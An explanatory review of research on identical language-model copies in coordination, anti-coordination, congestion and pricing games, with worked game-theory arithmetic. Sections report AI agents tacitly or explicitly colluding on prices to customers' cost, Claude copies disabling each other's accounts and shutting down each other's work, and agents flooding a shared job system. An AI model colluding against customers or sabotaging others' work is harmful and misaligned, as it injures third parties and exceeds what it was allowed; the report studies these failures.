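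The models often gave different answers when they had to match than when they answered freely. They said "1" 6 percent of the time when asked simply for a positive number, but 79 percent of the time when they had to match. When they had to match on a letter, they chose E half the time, although it was only their fifth most popular choice otherwise. 1 is the first positive number, and E is the most common letter in English text. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, which means it stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it.

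The table probably understates how much the models responded to the incentive to match. The prompts for both games included an instruction to think thoroughly, but the plain request did not. When the researchers added this instruction to the plain request, which has no incentive, the copies' agreement rate fell to 45 percent.

Some models were much better at differing than others. Copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed 93 percent of the time when they were supposed to differ, about as often as in the other two conditions. Copies of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed only 11 and 12 percent of the time. The answers date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

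Ballestero and colleagues also tried to make the copies less alike by giving them personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 of the human participants. This made the copies' answers more like people's, but the copies still agreed significantly more often than people did when they had to differ. When different models played each other, personas made them worse at matching and no better at differing.

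### Reasoning about sameness, or just being the same

Copies could match because each works out that the other thinks as it does, or simply because they have the same habits. Ballestero and colleagues' results mostly support the second explanation. Copies agreed about 20 percentage points more often than pairs of different models under all three conditions (22, 20 and 19 points). Incentives to match or differ changed agreement by similar amounts in both kinds of pair, so the models understood the game, but copies started from a higher level of agreement and the gap barely changed.

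In these tests, the researchers told models only that their partner was another language model. When they instead described the partner as an identical copy, the agreement rate rose by 1.7 percentage points in games that rewarded matching and fell by 2.0 points in games that rewarded differing. The models' written reasoning changed much more. They wrote more about options that would stand out to both players when they had to match, and more about randomizing when they had to differ.

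The models thus often reasoned correctly but did not act on that reasoning successfully. When they had to differ, the strategy they wrote about most often was choosing something obscure. This works with a partner who finds different things obscure, but a copy may think of the same obscure city.

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models in games where the prompt always said that the other players ran the same model. The tests covered seven kinds of two-player game with up to ten actions. They included coordination and anti-coordination games, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, which is similar to Hawk-Dove. Each copy gave a probability for every action, from which the researchers calculated the pair's expected total payoff, *a*. They compared it with *N*, the payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy:

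Score = (*a* − *N*)/(*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*)/(*N* − *W*) otherwise

Here *O* is the best possible total payoff and *W* is the worst, so scores run from −1 to 1.

Two commercial models did well. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best outcome in five of the seven kinds of game, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four. Results varied widely among the other 11 models, which were smaller and open. Several scored above zero in coordination games but below −0.5 in anti-coordination games. In the supplier game, where copies that toss fair coins score 0, a score of −0.5 means the copies differ only a quarter of the time. Two copies that each pick North 85 percent of the time would differ about that often.

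Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can partly use the knowledge that they face copies of themselves. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they describe no comparison in which models lacked that knowledge. A deterministic model playing a copy of itself gets a perfect score in a simple coordination game whether or not it knows who its partner is.

The prisoner's dilemma is a better test because two copies can match by both defecting as well as by both cooperating. With its payoffs in the earlier table, the score equals the probability that each copy cooperates, and most of the models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. They could be using the superrational reasoning that Hofstadter described, or they may cooperate with any partner. Only testing them with other kinds of partner could distinguish these explanations.

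GPT-5.6 Luna's high scores surprisingly include anti-coordination. The arithmetic above shows that copies with identical inputs cannot score above 0 if every mismatch has the same payoff, so something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also say that they queried the two copies "as Players 1 and 2". If the prompts showed which player was which, the stronger models may have used this to take different roles.

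Adding more copies made the games harder. In another set of games, two teams of two or three copies each had to coordinate without communicating. Most of the open models did worse than the Nash baseline in several of the games with two possible actions, and nearly all did worse in nearly every game with three. A copy with one partner has to guess only one other choice, but a team of three with three actions can split across them in ten ways. The researchers left the two commercial models out of these tests because of the cost, so stronger models might do better.

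### How well models randomize

Copies that cannot tell themselves apart have to randomize to act differently. A language model chooses each token by a random draw, but the draw is like a fair coin toss only if the model gives "heads" and "tails" equal probability, which depends on its weights.

*Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (Van Koevering and Kleinberg, 2024) found that language models usually do not choose evenly when asked to flip a fair coin. At a temperature of 1, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 always answered heads, and GPT-4 did so 89 percent of the time. Two copies of GPT-4 that used this coin flip to choose between two suppliers would differ only about 20 percent of the time (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), instead of half the time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 weakened the bias in most of the models but did not remove it, and at higher temperatures the text became unusable.

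When the models simulated 20 coin flips, they switched between heads and tails too often. Even at higher temperatures, most models switched about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. Llama 3 began 97 percent of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. Two copies of it that used such sequences to choose their moves in a repeated game would make the same first four moves about 95 percent of the time.

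The switching does not seem to come from memorized examples, because the researchers found hardly any coin-flip sequences in large collections of text. The switching also appeared when they described the task differently, such as randomly assigning patients to treatment or control.

People share these biases. About 80 percent of people also start with heads when they make up coin flips, so two people who chose a supplier this way would differ only 32 percent of the time. Yet in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, people who had to differ did so 96 percent of the time. Their advantage probably came less from randomizing well than from having different lives, which bring different cities and foods to mind.

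Copies differed more often than in the main experiment when Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Their agreement rate fell to 12 percent, from 26 percent when the same models were only told to differ. Two copies drawing at random from the same 100 answers would agree 1 percent of the time, so the picks were still far from random, though some topics, such as months, have fewer than 100 answers. Agreement fell further, to 4 percent, when one copy used the list and the other answered in the usual way.

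At the highest temperature each model allowed, copies agreed less often under all three conditions, so they got better at differing and worse at matching. The reverse happened at the lowest temperature. At every temperature, people were better than copies at differing and worse at matching.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg, who tested models that are now old, recommend an external random number generator for anyone who needs fair random choices. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) instead proposes a prompting method that reduces the bias in models' coin flips. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, private identifiers served as an external source of randomness for copies of the much newer GPT-6 Sol.

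### Why training may not teach copies to differ

Copies may never learn to differ through practice if they learn together from the same starting point, according to Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues in *The Symmetry Trap*. They study learning by gradient steps, in which each agent repeatedly makes a small change in whatever direction most improves its payoff.

The supplier game shows how this can fail. Suppose agent 1 picks North with probability *p* and agent 2 does so with probability *q*. Each gets 1 if they differ, so the expected payoff of each is

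*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

This payoff changes at the rate 1 − 2*q* as *p* increases and at the rate 1 − 2*p* as *q* increases. If the agents start with the same probability, the two rates are equal, so both agents make the same change and remain identical. Their probabilities move toward one half and stop there, which gives an expected payoff of one half, although the agents could get 1 by always choosing different suppliers.

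This stopping point is unstable. If *p* and *q* are not quite equal, the gap between them changes at the rate

(1 − 2*q*) − (1 − 2*p*) = 2(*p* − *q*)

so it keeps growing until one agent always picks North and the other always picks South. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle point, because the agents move toward it from some directions and away from it in others. Identical agents approach it only from the directions that lead in.

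Karuturi and colleagues prove that identical learners reach the symmetric mixed equilibrium in symmetric anti-coordination games. They call the resulting loss the Price of Monoculture. In the example above, any difference eventually grows, but they also derive a threshold below which differences between agents are too small for them to leave this equilibrium. They found sharp changes at the predicted thresholds in experiments with simple learning agents, with language models playing Hawk-Dove repeatedly, and with firms choosing how much to produce.

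Random variation in experience can lead two agents with separate weights to learn different choices. Copies of one language model cannot diverge this way, because the developer trains a single set of weights and every copy gets the same update. The model can still learn a rule that gives the copies different actions, such as "buyer 1 goes to North", but only if something in the input distinguishes them.

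Retraining one copy afterward would not help by itself. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) considers agents that share a payoff and a policy. If no small change to the shared policy raises the payoff, the policy is a Nash equilibrium, so at least two agents have to change before they can do better.

### Matching prices at the buyer's expense

Matching can benefit the copies while harming everyone else. Suppose several sellers offer similar products. They all earn more if they all charge a high price, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the others. The sellers therefore face a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means higher prices for customers.

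Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents could not communicate, but each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers instructed them to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or telling them that the rival was a computer, let alone a copy. The agents nevertheless soon charged more than the competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium price for a single round.

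A small change to the instructions substantially affected prices. One version repeated the emphasis on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both versions, but they were higher with the first, where the firms' combined profit came close to what a monopolist would earn.

Part of the reason was that agents with the first version wrote more often in their plans about avoiding a price war. To test whether the plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the game from there. The agent then charged substantially more. The agents also tended to raise or cut their prices when a rival did, which can keep prices high without an agreement between sellers.

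Copies might find this easier than other sellers would, because each can more easily guess how the others will react. But Fish and colleagues also found high prices when the firms used different pricing algorithms, and when they used the newer GPT-5.2. Lee (2026) tested this more directly in *Who Leads and Who Collects* by simulating markets with four firms, run either by copies of one model or by a mixture of models. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with as little reasoning as possible, and ran each kind of market 20 times.

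In Lee's market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximizes joint profit is 2.05. When every firm charges 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08. The collusion index below is 0 when average profit equals the competitive level and 1 when it equals the monopoly level.

| Models running the four firms | Collusion index | Average price |
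|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Copies of the same model did not always collude successfully. The GPT copies had the lowest index because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the markets of copies, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The market with one of each model was less collusive than the average market of copies, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. Lee also cites an experiment with two-firm markets by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of copies.

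The copies were most visibly alike in their opening prices. Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the copies then stayed at 3.00 permanently. The agents described this in their notes as stable cooperation, but the price was bad for customers and left each firm earning less than half of what it would have earned under competition.

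Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar pricing game with three to eight agents. Agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. An antitrust violation generally requires an agreement between sellers, so the second case would be much harder to prosecute.

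### Copies at work

Anthropic also observed copies of its Claude models on more open-ended tasks. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code named "mvp-game-loop". In more than one run of a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, even though they could talk to one another, and this cut their rewards. These are selected examples, and Anthropic reports no human groups for comparison. It expects agents in the real world to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they will not all be Claude.

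In some cases, communication helped copies divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. They built tools, specialized in different kinds of flaw and found 266 flaws. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 while processing about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the assigned areas, and within the assigned areas the two methods were about equally efficient. The two sets of agents found only 12 of the same flaws, so how the copies were organized strongly affected what they found.

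In another test, agents that could communicate were each asked to make something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Copies can also fail to use the differences they do have. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the worse option, while the facts that favored the better one were divided among them. After discussion, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of people make the same mistake, so it is not unique to copies.

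Shared weights do not give copies a shared goal either. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon treated each other's work as deliberate interference. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Newer models were better at ending the conflict. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs, while in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled.

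The most extreme failure came when the copies wanted the same thing. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

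## Many copies competing for limited capacity

The job system in Anthropic's test suffered from congestion. Each agent benefited from access only if few enough others tried to use it at the same moment. Roads, charging points, delivery trucks and computing services work the same way. In the supplier game, the two buyers have to avoid each other. In a larger group, some copies can make the same choice, as long as the right number choose each option.

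### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, introduced the best-known model of this kind, inspired by El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go. They enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come, and otherwise would rather have stayed home. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

Suppose all 100 are copies that make the same forecast and act on it alike. If they forecast fewer than 60 people, all 100 go, and if they forecast more than 60, nobody does. A forecast of exactly 60 is also wrong, because the copies all respond to it the same way and attendance is still 0 or 100. Every definite forecast is therefore wrong, and every copy makes the wrong choice every week. More careful reasoning doesn't help if all the copies do it. A copy may realize that a forecast of 35 will fill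 the bar and decide to stay home, but the others do the same and the bar is empty.

Arthur's simulated people avoided this because their forecasts differed. He gave each person a few random forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and each acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60. At any time, about 40 percent of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60 percent predicted fewer, although people kept switching between the two groups. If everyone had the same rules, they would all agree on which had been most accurate, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

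Challet, Marsili and Ottino point out in *Shedding light on El Farol* that an average attendance of 60 is not much of an achievement. People who predict attendance by picking a random number between 0 and 100 will pick one below 60 about 60 percent of the time, so they also fill the bar to 60 on average. Keeping attendance close to 60 from week to week is harder. In one of their simulations, people who learned which of their strategies worked did worse at this than people who went at random. The learners remembered only whether the bar had been crowded in each of the last two weeks. With four possible histories, there were only 16 possible strategies, so in a crowd of a hundred or more, many people had the same ones.

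### Same policy, separate draws

Copies can also decide at random whether to go. Suppose each of the 100 copies independently goes with probability 0.6. Attendance then averages 60 with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9, and falls between 50 and 70 on about 97 percent of nights. A forecast of this range would usually be right, even if every copy heard it, because going and staying home would be about equally good choices.

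Now suppose the copies' choices are correlated. If *N* copies each go with probability *p* and each pair of choices has correlation ρ, the variance of attendance is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

This is the arithmetic of the variance floor again, for a total instead of an average.

| Correlation between copies' choices | Standard deviation of attendance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 35 |
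| 1 | 49 |

In every row, the copies follow the same policy and each goes on 60 percent of nights. If they choose independently, the size of the crowd is predictable even though nobody can predict what any one copy will do. With a correlation of 1, the bar gets 100 people on 60 percent of nights and nobody on the rest. The damage therefore comes from correlated choices, not from identical policies, which *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) also stresses.

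The probability *p* that each copy goes to the bar also has to be right. With *p* at 0.6, the bar has 60 or more people on 54 percent of nights. With *p* at 0.5, that happens on only 3 percent of nights, but about ten usable places stay empty. If the model's weights set *p* at 0.7, the bar is nearly always crowded, even when the copies draw independently, because they all have the same bias.

### The minority game

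In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang reduced El Farol to a simpler problem, the minority game. An odd number of agents, *N*, each pick one of two sides, and the agents on the less popular side win. If picking one side counts as +1 and the other as −1, the sum of the choices, *A*, is the difference in size between the two sides. Researchers use volatility, σ²/*N*, to measure how badly the group coordinates, where σ² is the variance of *A*. If neither side is more popular on average, σ² is the average of *A*².

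When every agent tosses a fair coin, *A*² averages *N*, so the volatility is 1. When copies all pick the same side, *A*² is *N*² and the volatility is *N*. The best result is a difference of one agent between the sides, which gives a volatility of 1/*N*. If choices have a pairwise correlation of ρ and neither side is favored overall, the volatility is 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. With 101 copies, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a volatility of 11.

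Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, show why good coordination is hard to reach. Every split that is as even as possible is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent who left the larger side would make the other side the larger one. With 11 agents there are 924 such splits, and identical agents have no basis for choosing the same one. The only equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy is for each to pick a side by tossing a coin.

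Marsili and colleagues also measure how predictable the group is to an outsider. They calculate the average of *A* for each state of the public information, such as each recent history of winning sides, and then average the squares of these values. If the result is positive, a newcomer too small to change the outcome can profit by picking the side that is less popular on average in the current state. Agents that toss coins score zero, and copies that all respond to the public information in the same way score *N*², the maximum.

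### A warning that kept a road crowded

In practice, language models can make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commuted repeatedly by one of two identical roads. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road, so it took 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all took the same road. Each copy saw its own recent trips and could change roads every day. The researchers varied the daily message sent to all the copies.

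| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may switch to that road | 95 |

With 50 agents, each unit of volatility adds 0.8 minutes to the average trip, so the average would be 60.8 minutes if each agent chose by coin toss. The trips of 95 and 96 minutes correspond to a volatility of about 44, close to the maximum of 50.

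Without a message, nearly all the copies changed roads every day to escape the previous day's traffic, so the congestion moved with them. With the warning, about 96 percent stayed on one road because they expected the others to leave it. Hardly anyone left, so the warning was wrong day after day. On a day when 47 copies took one road and 3 took the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it lasted for all 100 rounds.

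Adding yesterday's travel times to the tip and warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also followed the tip less often when it came with the warning, but they did not settle permanently on one road. Neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on. The lock-in may therefore be specific to one small model with its reasoning turned off.

Warning only some of the copies worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every copy saw only the travel times, 65 when five of them got the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all of them did. Copies that saw only the times chose the less crowded road about 70 percent of the time, while warned copies chose it about 4 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the group gets the warning, the average share choosing that road is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 4, or about 50 percent, which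 is the even split the group needs.

Groups of 20 people stayed near an even split between the roads, with or without the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's trips averaged 44 minutes.

### When a better model stops paying

In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) work out how long a firm with a stronger model can outguess its competitors as they adopt the same model. In their version of the minority game, a share *f* of the agents run a frontier model and the rest run a weaker one. After any given history, the weaker agents lean toward one side, each picking it with probability ½ + ε. A frontier agent detects the lean and picks the other side with probability *q*.

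Count a choice of the crowd's side as +1 and the other side as −1. The average choice of a weaker agent is then (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε, and that of a frontier agent is (1 − *q*) − *q* = −(2*q* − 1). Across the whole population, the average choice is

*D* = 2ε(1 − *f*) − (2*q* − 1)*f*

While *D* is above zero, the crowd's side is the larger one and opposing it pays. Each additional frontier agent lowers *D*. It reaches zero when 2ε(1 − *f*) = (2*q* − 1)*f*, which happens at the share

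*f*\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2*q* − 1)

If ε is 0.1 and *q* is 0.8, *f*\* is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, so the advantage is gone once a quarter of the agents have the better model. A still better model loses its advantage at a smaller share of agents, because the agents using it oppose the crowd more reliably. If *q* is 1, *f*\* falls to about 0.17.

Beyond *f*\*, the outcome depends on how the frontier agents treat one another. Under herding, each keeps opposing the crowd as if no other agent were doing so, and together they make their side the larger one. Under sharing, only as many of them oppose the crowd as can win by doing so. The table shows how many more points per round a frontier agent gains than a weaker one in a large population, when a win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1.

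| Share running the frontier model | Herding | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | +0.2 |

Sharing requires some frontier agents to take the losing side each round, and copies that cannot communicate have no way to decide which ones. They can get the same average result if each replaces enough of its choices with coin tosses, but the fraction required rises with the model's popularity. In this example, the copies would have to toss a coin for at least two-thirds of their choices when half the population runs the model, and for at least 96 percent when nine-tenths does. Tossing a coin for a fixed half of their choices would raise the share at which the reversal occurs from 0.25 to 0.4, but would not prevent it.

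Chong and colleagues ran a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. Agents saw the last three winning sides, their own recent choices and their score. In some runs, every agent also received a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The predictions in the table are for groups of 11 and use values of ε and *q* estimated from the models' behavior.

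| Frontier agents out of 11 | Measured advantage | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts | Measured with private random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.03 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.24 |

The results fit herding much better than sharing, but each measured value is an average of only one to three runs, with 50 scored rounds per run. The advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be chance, and that lone frontier agent still lost more rounds than it won. The value of −0.33 comes from two runs, and the −0.24 beside it comes from one. The advantage disappeared at a share of about 0.13, close to the predicted *f*\* of 0.14, but the prediction has a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.25, so many other results would also have agreed with it.

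The reversal can also occur if the frontier model ignores the crowd. Six of 11 agents that usually follow the same rule, whatever it is, will often form the majority, and a rule that ignored the crowd would give −0.28. In the groups with six frontier copies, the copies' choices had a correlation of about 0.25. In groups made up entirely of frontier agents, the volatility was 2.59, which is worse than coin tosses would produce but far below the 11 that perfectly matched copies would produce. These agents lost an average of 0.40 per round, compared with about 0.25 for agents that toss coins.

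Private random numbers reduced the correlation between frontier agents from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two frontier agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed it in groups with three. The numbers never produced a clear advantage, and the models seem to have made little use of them. An agent could have chosen at random by picking side A whenever its number was below one half, but frontier agents' choices matched this rule only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. GPT-6 Sol did much better with the private identifiers in the experiment on taking part in a task, so the failure may be specific to the model or prompt used here.

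### Overload in small groups

Mori and Johnson treated the El Farol problem as a safety question. In each round, groups of three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource with one or two units available, and the system overloaded if requests exceeded the supply. Across 43 runs, the agents did no better than random choice and often did worse. With four agents and two units, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.8 percent for groups of smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If each agent had independently made a request with probability equal to capacity divided by group size, the rate would have been 31 percent. For groups of three, this baseline is 26 percent with one unit and 30 percent with two.

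The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence that capability makes overload worse. The runs also differed in group size, capacity, the personalities assigned in the prompts and the method of adding randomness. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may explain part of the gap, and they report no confidence intervals.

The agents also had no reason to match the random baseline. They were told to maximize their own payoff, which was +1 for requesting when there was room or holding back when there was not, and −1 otherwise. With four agents and two units, the symmetric Nash equilibrium of a single round is for each agent to request with probability 0.65, which overloads the system 57 percent of the time. The smaller models therefore behaved close to how self-interested players would, while the larger ones requested too often.

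Many of the overloads in Mori and Johnson's data seem to have happened because agents made requests too often, although Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike and so act together. In groups of three with one unit, agents that the prompt described as optimists overloaded the system 89 percent of the time, and cautious ones did so 25 percent of the time. Yet the agents' choices within these groups were almost uncorrelated from round to round. Three independent agents that each make a request 80 percent of the time would overload the system 90 percent of the time. The optimists needed to make requests less often, and better random draws would not have helped them.

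The same problem affects *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), which used seven agents running small, old models such as GPT-2. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, independent random requests at the matching rate overloaded the system least, and both a mix of models and learning from experience made overload worse. When capacity was higher, the more sophisticated groups did best. Johnson attributes this reversal to the size of the factions that formed among the agents. But he also reports that demand in those groups stayed at three or four agents even when there was room for more. Seven agents that each toss a fair coin also average 3.5 requests, and they would overload two units 77 percent of the time but five units only 6 percent of the time. The sophisticated groups' apparent success at higher capacity may therefore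 be partly due to leaving some of that capacity unused.

Copies can come closer to the capacity limit when they learn of crowding as it happens and can keep adjusting. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports an experiment that placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. The copies started in different places, could talk to their neighbors and had no assigned goal. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit. One copy repeatedly left to make room for others.

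Copies can do worse when they see more of one another's past choices. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5 7B play El Farol with a capacity of 70 percent. By default, each copy saw only a summary of the last round. When copies could see more of the others' past choices, the group's total payoff tended to fall, because the copies reacted to the same choices and their attendance became more synchronized. In games that rewarded acting alike, seeing more choices generally helped or made no difference.

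### A market that pushes back

The minority game's rules stay the same however crowded one side becomes, but in a market, a popular seller runs out of stock or raises its price, and buyers go elsewhere. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market with these responses. Fifty AI agents each arranged one truckload a day for 30 days, choosing among 20 carriers. Each agent had a priority, such as low cost or reliability, and ranked three carriers. The platform offered the load to those three in order until one had room, and if none did, the load went undelivered. The carriers' combined capacity was 1.3 times the average demand, and each carrier raised its price when it had to turn loads away. Customer ratings built up as carriers completed deliveries.

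On the first day, the most popular carrier was already the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents, depending on the run. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash favored the same carrier when given the same set. It was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers that already had a track record, so choosing it was reasonable for any one shipper, but it could not serve them all.

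This consensus weakened over the following week. By the end of the month, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices had fallen from 79 percent to 42 percent. Random choice would have given them 18 percent. In one run, the original favorite fell from 74 percent to about 12 percent of first choices, while its price rose to the maximum allowed.

To find out which rule was responsible, Ezaki and colleagues slowed the price changes to half and then to a fifth of their normal speed. The favorite lost customers more slowly, but by the end of the month its share was about the same at every speed. They conclude that the capacity limits spread the customers out by sending rejected loads to other carriers, and that prices determined how fast.

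The rejected loads also helped new carriers. In many markets, a seller without reviews gets no customers and so never gets any reviews. Here, agents that could not use the favorite or found it too expensive tried unknown carriers. One carrier with a true reliability of 0.90 started with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, delivered 81 loads and finished with a rating of 0.84. Displaying each carrier's true reliability instead of its rating did not change how concentrated demand was at the end. Reliability had no effect on deliveries in this simulation, so the agents lost nothing by ignoring it.

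The correction raised the average price shippers paid from 0.53 to 0.96 over the month. Their surplus, the value of the deliveries minus what they paid, fell by half.

The correction also depended on the agents differing enough from one another. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the language models with a single fixed formula that scored every carrier on price, rating, capacity and specialty, all 50 shippers ranked the same three carriers, and only 23 percent of loads were delivered. Three average carriers can handle about 20 percent of demand, so most of the market's trucks stood idle. Prices still responded, but when the favorites became too expensive, the shippers all switched to the same next choices. The language model agents had different priorities and made varied choices, and about 90 percent of their loads were delivered. Real firms would probably differ more than these agents,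 whose prompts differed only in the stated priority and each agent's own load and history.

Agents were also less likely to choose the same carriers when each saw only a random selection of them, because the favorite was missing from many of the lists. Among GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share was between 26 and 31 percent when lists had up to ten carriers, and 43 percent when they had all 20. Gemini agents followed the same pattern, reaching 51 percent with all 20, while Claude agents stayed between 25 and 31 percent at every list length.

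Showing agents how much room each carrier had left that day helped most. It cut the top three carriers' final share from 46 percent to 29 percent and doubled shippers' surplus. Shuffling the lists less or displaying each carrier's popularity had no clear effect, and splitting the agents among the three companies' models lowered the share only to 41 percent, which could be chance. The figures for remaining room changed with each booking, so later agents saw different information from earlier ones. Copies that would have picked the same carrier at the same moment could therefore pick different ones, and almost all loads were delivered.

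## Shared errors in markets

In the simulated freight market, crowding partly corrected itself because a busy carrier turned loads away and raised its price. Financial markets have a similar correction, since a fall in a share's price attracts bargain hunters. But some investors sell because the price has fallen. If many of them follow the same rule, their sales push the price down further, which triggers more sales.

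### How selling feeds on itself

The price of a share responds to the difference between buy and sell orders, so trades that offset one another barely move it. As with attendance at the El Farol bar, even a weak correlation between decisions matters. Among a thousand traders who are equally likely to buy or sell, a correlation of 0.1 makes the typical difference between buy and sell orders ten times as large as it would be if they decided independently.

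In the crash of October 1987, much of the selling was correlated because investors used the same kind of formula. They sold shares as prices fell to limit their losses, a strategy called portfolio insurance. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), investors managed $60–90 billion of shares this way, and a handful of institutions did a large part of the selling. On October 19, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent.

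Suppose an investor has $100, never wants to have less than $80, and keeps three times the difference, or $60, in shares. If share prices fall by 10 percent, her shares are worth $54 and she has $94 in total. The difference is now $14, so she sells $12 worth of shares to bring her holding down to $42. This is a sensible precaution for one investor, but if many do the same, their sales push prices down again and they have to sell more under the same formula.

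Let κ be the further fall that these sales cause for each 1 percent fall in price. An initial fall of Δ then grows to

Δ(1 + κ + κ² + …) = Δ / (1 − κ)

A 4 percent fall becomes 8 percent if κ is 0.5 and 20 percent if κ is 0.8. In this simple version, κ is proportional to the share of the market that follows the rule. If κ is 0.5 when a tenth of the market follows the rule, it reaches 1 when a fifth does, and the fall then has no limit.

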